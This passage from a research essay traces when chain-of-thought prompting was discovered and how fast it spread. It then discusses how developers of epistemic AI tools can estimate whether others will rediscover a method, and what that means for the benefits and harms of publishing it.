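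Tests on older models favour Christiano, because they suggest that models didn't become good enough on a single date. Kojima and colleagues' prompt helped the original GPT-3 far less than the 2022 version. LaMDA's gain was also modest, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that smaller models' results got worse.

However, the players and Robertson were getting something useful out of GPT-3 in 2020. Gwern's directory also lists a 2020 prompt that scored 69% on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had reported about 50%, which is close to guessing. The GSM8K result is stronger evidence, because a GPT-3 model with only 6 billion parameters did four times as well with written steps as without them, once OpenAI had trained it to write them. The threshold of around 100 billion parameters therefore applied to prompting the models of 2022,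 and a lab that took the idea seriously in 2020 could have trained a smaller model to use it.

That same result makes it hard to argue that the leading labs were unaware of the idea. OpenAI had measured the benefit by October 2021, three months before Wei and colleagues posted their paper, and must have started collecting the solutions earlier. Google had its scratchpad results by November. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until early 2021, so his statement that people in labs often discussed the idea carries some weight, but it is a recollection from someone who had taken a side in the argument. Dated messages or experiment logs from OpenAI and Google for 2020 and 2021 would be much better evidence, but neither company has published any. Reisner's article strengthened the players' claim to priority, which was never the main point in dispute.

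A better test of the models themselves would be to give the original GPT-3 the worked examples from 2022 and score it on GSM8K and a wide range of other tasks. Outsiders could have done this until January 2024, when OpenAI withdrew that model from its service. OpenAI could still run the test, and others could use freely available models from 2021 as a rough substitute.

Conjecture was right that the technique would matter a great deal. In 2023 Christiano asked what significant capability had come from training models to use chains of thought, and by late 2024 o1 was an obvious answer. A 2026 estimate by Woodruff and colleagues, listed in Gwern's directory, shows how much current models depend on writing out their reasoning. Without a chain of thought, frontier models had an even chance of solving problems that take a person about three minutes.

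The technique's slow spread did not necessarily matter as much. Later findings suggest it could have been discovered in other ways. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that models trained on problems with checkable answers "spontaneously" learn to break them into intermediate calculations. In 2024 Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou found that ordinary pretrained models often produce step-by-step reasoning without a special prompt if a program makes them continue from a less likely first word. Neither finding is a clean test of what would have happened without the earlier papers, because by then the models had learned from web pages full of worked reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero had instructions to reason before answering. But both make it less likely that the whole line of work depended on one group's publication.

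The dates also limit how much the lag could have delayed reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, 32 months after Wei and colleagues' paper, so knowing about chains of thought was not enough to build one. If the earlier lag had delayed o1 by the full eighteen months, OpenAI would otherwise have announced it in March 2023, the month it released GPT-4. A delay of a few months is more plausible. Without the lag, more people might have experimented with training on written reasoning, or investment might have risen sooner.

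## Judging in advance whether others will find a method

In July 2020 an observer could have guessed that many people would soon find chain-of-thought prompting, because everyone with access to GPT-3 could see it getting simple sums wrong and could try a remedy in a few minutes. A developer of epistemic AI with an unpublished method has to make the same kind of guess. Some features of the method, and of the problem it solves, suggest whether other people are likely to find it. The developer has to rely on these because there are no rival papers yet whose dates could be compared, and the average rate of multiple discovery across a whole science is weak evidence about one method.

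### Importance that people can see beforehand

The best evidence concerns a project's importance, measured by citations. Protein structures that several teams solved went on to receive more citations than the rest (26 against 17 in five years), but scientists don't know how often a project will be cited when they choose it. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) therefore predicted each structure's citations from facts available before anyone started work, such as the protein's organism and the number of existing papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race between teams than those at the 10th percentile.

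Even among the most promising structures, only about one in ten had a visible rival. The true share is probably higher, because Hill and Stein counted a race only if the losing team had finished its structure before the winner's became public. They also ran an experiment with researchers from several sciences, randomly varying how promising a project appeared. The researchers expected more competition for the more promising projects, so the pattern probably extends beyond proteins, although the experiment measured expectations rather than actual rivals.

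Clancy adds two weaker findings that support the same conclusion. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey, scientists whose work was cited more were more likely to say that somebody had beaten them to a result. Patent examiners also more often rejected later applications because of patents that were valuable by other measures, such as whether the owner kept paying the renewal fees.

Ideas that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect" attract few rivals, so Clancy considers them fragile. If one researcher gives up on such an idea, it may be a long time before anyone else tries it. The high rate of multiples among Potter's famous inventions is only weak evidence against this, as he concedes. Potter's list also leaves out any invention that everybody missed, which is the case that worries Clancy.

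A developer has to consider whether the people who could work on a method can see that it is important. A method that helps voters judge a pension reform might be very valuable even if no one at a frontier lab has a reason to think about it.

### Inputs, tests, demand and near-misses

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter suggests that inventors arrive at the same invention because they face the same pressing problems and draw on the same materials. Rusting steel was an expensive nuisance everywhere, and seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. Between 1786 and 1831, people in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts to build a reaping machine. Lemley likewise attributes multiple inventions to demand and to new or cheaper starting materials. He writes that inventions that truly have only one inventor often come from an accident or a mistake in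 an experiment.

In machine learning, the starting materials are models, data, computing power and people to judge the results. If a method needs only a prompt and a commercial model, thousands of groups have the materials to find it. If it needs records of how 500 analysts revised their forecasts, and only one organisation has such records, nobody else can find it the same way.

How the developer found the method also helps predict whether others will find it. If it was the obvious response to a weakness in a model released last month, other people are probably working on the same weakness. If it came from a bug that shuffled the evidence and improved the answers, fewer people are likely to repeat the accident.

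Rediscovery is more likely when ideas are easy to test, because people will try ones they only half believe in. It is also more likely when success is clearly defined. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, chose structural biology partly because two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer by similar methods. They contrast this with economics, where two papers on how the minimum wage affects employment may differ so much that the first does not pre-empt the second. Many groups can work on a problem that open without finding the same method.

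Commercial demand funds more attempts, but customers usually want a result and do not mind which method produces it. Strong demand is therefore better evidence that others will find some substitute for a method than that they will find the method itself.

Published near-misses need more interpretation. A failed attempt shows that somebody was looking for the method, and the reason it failed suggests whether others will soon find it. If the attempt lacked something that has recently become available, rivals may be close. For example, having a model write Python for mathematics problems gave poor results with PaLM but good ones with Codex. An unexplained failure can instead discourage people from trying, as early results with written-out solutions on the MATH problems may have done.

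These features overlap. A visibly important problem attracts customers, and the customers attract companies, so a developer who counts all three as separate evidence will overestimate the rate.

Researchers may overestimate the chance that someone else will find the same result. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely it was that a rival would publish first while their own finished paper was under review. The average guess was 27%, but the actual rate in the data was about 3%. This error mostly causes scientists needless worry. A developer who wants to publish a risky method has an additional reason to overestimate, because a high chance of rediscovery makes publishing look harmless.

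One safeguard is to list the groups that have all the inputs and a reason to try, and to check what each has published in the past year. Another is to give several AI models the public literature and the problem, ask each for solutions many times, and count how often the method appears. If it appears in a third of the answers, anyone who asks the same question could get it right away. The developer has to describe the problem as an outsider would, because a helpful description can contain most of the discovery, as it did when Herbert Simon described Planck's problem to his lunch companions.

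### How people in epistemic AI have reasoned

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden considers which projects would still matter after a few years. He expects many improvements to become irrelevant, either because models with more computing power solve the problem by default or because companies with more resources do the same work better. He therefore advises against projects that industry already has huge incentives to pursue, such as building agents that can work on longer tasks or easily navigate interfaces made for people.

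One project he recommends is running experiments to learn which arguments, and which ways of breaking down a question, help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify. Another is having AI systems write large numbers of forecasting questions and later check what happened. More computing power makes that second project more productive rather than obsolete.

Finnveden's advice is mainly about wasted effort, but it also bears on harm. He recommends against research on pretraining models with synthetic data (text that other models have written) because it would be very useful for AI capabilities, so he expects capabilities researchers to explore it without help. Here, the method's usefulness to industry suggests both that it could be harmful and that others would soon find it anyway.

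His criteria also steer developers towards methods with long replacement delays, where a mistake about harm has the largest effect. He partly addresses this by favouring AI that helps people understand and predict the world over AI that helps them build new technologies. He suspects this is the safer direction but is not confident.

In April 2022, Ought, a non-profit AI lab, described its research assistant Elicit on the Effective Altruism Forum. Elicit used language models to help people search and summarise scientific papers. A reader asked whether it might speed up research on AI capabilities more than it sped up safety research.

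Andreas Stuhlmüller, an Ought co-founder who posts as stuhlmueller, accepted that Elicit would contribute something to capabilities, but he expected it to reduce existential risk overall by leading to more and better thinking about such risks and by shifting machine learning towards systems that are easier to align. He argued that the worry applies only if Elicit is very useful, in which case it should also be very useful in other fields, such as AI safety, and the benefits would grow along with the harm. Ought planned to increase the benefits relative to the harm by supporting safety research, especially conceptual research, though he admitted that it was not yet doing this very well. Given that plan, he wrote, "it would be surprising if Elicit helped a lot with ML capabilities" compared with tools and organisations explicitly pursuing them. He later added that this was a current guess,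 and that Ought would change its plans if the harm turned out to outweigh the benefits.

Stuhlmüller's reply is about the ratio of benefit to harm, and he did not argue that somebody else would have built Elicit anyway. He gives some reason to think that benefit and harm rise together, but little reason to think the benefit is larger. If a tool saves every researcher a tenth of their time, safety research gains no ground on capabilities research, and powerful AI arrives sooner. He also says little about other labs copying Elicit's methods, although the reader had suggested that this would be easy. One of the two benefits, a shift in machine learning towards Ought's approach, requires other developers to copy that approach.

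Four months later, in Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, the lab did use an argument about replacement. When somebody asked whether Elicit would help people who deliberately look for one-sided evidence, Ought said it expected a slight advantage for them at first, but that in the longer term Elicit would probably be no more useful to them than other language-model search tools. By the same reasoning, other tools would soon be about as good at ordinary literature searches, which reduces the benefit Ought could claim. Elicit also looked for papers that reached different conclusions from the one a user was reading. Competitors had less commercial reason to add that feature, so more of its benefit may have depended on Ought.

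By 2026 the models were much better. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the shortage is now often of development effort, and that people could already build several very useful tools that nobody has built. If so, widely available inputs are not enough to make rediscovery quick. But the article predicts that AI will automate more of the research and engineering, so that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could build strong tools quickly. The remaining obstacles would include getting people to trust the right tools and finding a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Developers can train a forecasting tool on actual outcomes, but they have no such check for a conceptual research tool, and training it on people's approval might make it persuasive instead of accurate. Automation may therefore shorten the replacement delay much more for forecasting methods than for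 conceptual ones.

### Two methods compared

Suppose one developer has found a better way for models to search the web. The model learns to detect when its sources all repeat one original report, and keeps searching until it finds an independent one. Suppose another developer has found a way for models to break down policy questions. When asked whether a congestion charge would make a city's air cleaner by 2035, the model splits the question into parts that a reader can check separately, then shows which parts the conclusion depends on most.

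Both methods are invented, and the rates and delays in the table are illustrative judgments, not measurements. The rates start from Clancy's figures of 2 to 3% a year for a typical paper and an assumed 10% for an important one, adjusted up or down for each method's features.

| | Searching the web | Breaking down policy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Visible importance | Obvious to every company with a chatbot | Obvious mainly to people already working on epistemic AI |
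| Groups with the inputs | All the large labs, many start-ups and universities | A few groups with both AI engineers and policy experts |
| Cost of a test | Hours, using public questions with known answers | Months, using human judges |
| Commercial demand | Very strong | Modest |
| Published near-misses | Many, from WebGPT onwards | Some, including Ought's work on Elicit |
| Rediscovery rate | 75% a year (range 50–90%) | 10% a year (range 3–30%) |
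| Average replacement delay | 9 months (range 5–17 months) | 9.5 years (range 3–33 years) |

The last row gives the average delay, which is −1/ln(1 − p) years if the yearly chance p stays constant. The range for the policy method is so wide that the developer should not rely on 9.5 years. But the longest plausible delay for the search method is shorter than the shortest plausible delay for the policy method, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either estimate.

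The low rate for the policy method rests partly on a 2022 argument by Ought. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes training a system on its final results from training it on whether each step of its reasoning is sound. For long-run policy questions, results arrive too late or not at all, so the reasoning steps have to be good. Ought thought that OpenAI and DeepMind preferred training on results even for some tasks where it worked worse, partly because they had better infrastructure for it. The later success of reasoning models, which learn from problems with checkable answers, has probably strengthened that preference.

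But when Ought was asked in 2022 who else wanted to work on breaking reasoning into steps, it named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. That is why the table gives 10% rather than the 2 or 3% of a typical paper.

The rate could also rise. Ought expected that if early advanced AI systems caused trouble, people would want systems with checkable steps for the most important decisions. Cheaper research by AI agents would also raise the rate. If the rate stays at 10% for three years and then jumps to 40%, the average delay falls from 9.5 years to about 4.

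### Less harm, but also less good

The more certain it is that others will soon build a method, the less harm one developer does by publishing it, and the less good. Suppose each year of earlier availability brings a benefit b and a harm h, and that D is the replacement delay in years. The net effect of publishing is then

D × (b − h)

A short delay makes this number small, but it does not make a harmful method beneficial. A developer who thinks the method does more harm than good therefore still has no reason to publish it.

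With b = 3 and h = 2 in arbitrary units, publishing the search method nine months early is worth 0.75, and publishing the policy method 9.5 years early is worth 9.5. If the developer has underestimated the harm and h is really 4, the totals become −0.75 and −9.5. Because much more could be gained or lost by publishing the policy method, its possible harms deserve much more careful study.

Before starting work, the developer also has to consider what else they could do with the time. If another project would be worth 1 unit, the search method is not worth developing even on the favourable estimate of harm, while the policy method is still easily worth developing. This is Finnveden's reason for avoiding work that industry will do anyway. Once the method exists, the developer can't get the time back, so only the effect of publishing matters.

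The sign of the net effect can change if the benefit and the harm have different replacement delays. In the Ought question-and-answer session, a reader objected that high-quality reasoning is close to general problem-solving and could help someone plan military robots. The policy method has the same weakness, since a model that is good at splitting up hard questions may also be good at planning other tasks. But companies that build agents have strong reasons to develop planning themselves, and may do so within a year. They have much less reason to find out which breakdowns help readers reach the truth. If the harm comes only from the planning ability and arrives one year early, while the benefit arrives 9.5 years early, the net effect is 9.5 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 24.5, even with the pessimistic estimate of harm.

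Developers should be suspicious of such a convenient result, because it depends on the claim that other people will soon supply the harmful part but not the useful part. They can test this claim by listing the likely users of each part and checking who is already working on it. They may also be able to publish the useful part separately, for example by releasing the results of the reader experiments but not the code that improves the model's planning.

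Even a short delay can matter a lot, because the first version of a tool can influence those that follow. Forethought argues that people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that are widely used, so an early tool may keep its position after better ones appear. If the search method became popular and led users to expect independent sources, later products might have to provide them too. If it only appeared to check for independence, users might go on trusting it long after a rival released a method that actually checked.
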